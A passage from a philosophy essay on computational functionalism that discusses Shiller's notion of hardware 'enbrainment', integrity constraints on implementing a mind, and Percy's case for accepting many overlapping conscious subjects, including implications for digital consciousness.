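A computational functionalist could instead look at how an algorithm fits the hardware that runs it. Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, calls a system "enbrained" to the degree that specific pieces of hardware carry out the major parts of its algorithm. The same components must do the same jobs over time, must not do many very different jobs, and must serve only that system. A chip designed solely for Bitcoin mining meets the condition on jobs well, because each part of the calculation has its own circuit. An ordinary computer does badly, because it uses the same processor for almost everything and moves data from place to place.

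Shiller thinks human brains are fairly enbrained, since many areas keep the same specialised roles for years. But they aren't perfectly enbrained if they have redundancy, where several mechanisms can perform one function at different times, or neural reuse, where one circuit takes part in different functions. Representational drift would also count against enbrainment if the roles belonged to individual neurons.

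Enbrainment would favour some processes over others if a theorist used it to count experiences, though Shiller does not offer it for that purpose. Suppose a stroke patient can repeat words either through a surviving dedicated pathway or through circuits that also serve several other tasks. The dedicated pathway is more enbrained, so a theorist could call it the better candidate for running the conscious algorithm.

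The rule works less well for duplicates. Each of the creature's three modules has its own hardware and does one job throughout, so each is fully enbrained. If two modules shared a component, both would become worse candidates because neither would have it to itself. A strict rule could accept two completely separate copies but reject both if they shared too much, even if each still ran the algorithm perfectly.

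The philosophical case for enbrainment comes partly from the problem that a complex object may seem to run almost any program if we group its states cleverly enough. Chalmers similarly requires each component of a program to have its own physical region. Shiller suggests that some functionalists look for minds only in systems that are already unified objects, with parts that exist independently of the roles they play, while others look for the right pattern of relations wherever it occurs. The first group has a reason to care about dedicated hardware that the second may lack.

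*Functionalism, integrity, and digital consciousness* (2024) develops the related idea that a system's parts must have a certain integrity for the system to implement a functional organisation properly. It proposes three constraints, which Shiller later summarises as concerning how long each part lasts, how it relates to the underlying material and what causal powers it has. Constraints like these could exclude Pruss's third mind, whose "double boxes" are pairs of distant components that he merely describes as one, but they wouldn't exclude a solid and lasting duplicate inside the same head.

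Such constraints also exclude systems that computational functionalists usually want to count as conscious. *Implementational considerations for digital consciousness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that several plausible constraints would prevent digital systems built with current techniques from being conscious, even if they had the same functional organisation as a human brain. Accepting these constraints would weaken the second benefit on Percy's list, because the arrangement of the hardware would matter even though its material would not. Enbrainment also comes in degrees and depends on which functions we count as the major parts of a mind. Shiller admits that the line between cognitive functions and the lower-level mechanisms beneath them could be "partly a matter of taste", which is an awkward basis for deciding whether something has an experience.

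### Accepting many subjects

Percy would rather stop looking for a rule that picks out one process. If every system that contains the conscious algorithm is conscious, computational theories can keep causal relevance and substrate neutrality, and lose only the ability to limit consciousness to a few systems. Percy doubts this is much of a loss, and cites Roelofs, who argues that overlapping minds are not absurd.

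Percy also suggests why we resist the idea. Young children learn to imagine what the world is like for others, and this ability would have evolved to focus on creatures whose responses could help or harm us. Noticing minds that overlap our own or that never respond to us would have offered no evolutionary advantage. This explanation gives us some reason to distrust the intuition that such minds don't exist, but no reason to think that they do.

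The most obvious objection to pluralism is that each of us seems to be one subject. But as with the creature's modules, it would seem this way however many subjects there were. A pluralist can even agree with Albantakis and colleagues that every experience is unified and definite, because that doesn't limit how many experiences there are.

One could still object that positing a single subject is simpler, since one subject would explain everything the person says and does. This is a better objection, but its strength depends on the theory of consciousness. If we believe that a process is sufficient for experience and find two instances of it, we need an extra rule to deny the second experience, so the theory with fewer subjects is no longer clearly simpler.

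Percy is less persuasive about the ethical consequences. Percy cites an argument by Gottlieb and Fischer that we have little obligation to subjects if we can't interact with them or know what is good or bad for them. That may apply to whatever experience a person and a river have together, but not to duplicates in a human brain, because a painkiller would reach them all and the person's complaints would be evidence of what each of them felt.

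Accepting many subjects removes the need to choose between several runs of the conscious algorithm, but a pluralist must still say which algorithm is conscious. If a brain contained both Kanai and Ma's loop and their row, a pluralist who thought that only the loop's steps were conscious would have to explain why the row's were not. If the pluralist counted both as conscious because they always gave the same answer, it would be hard to deny that Blockhead was conscious too.
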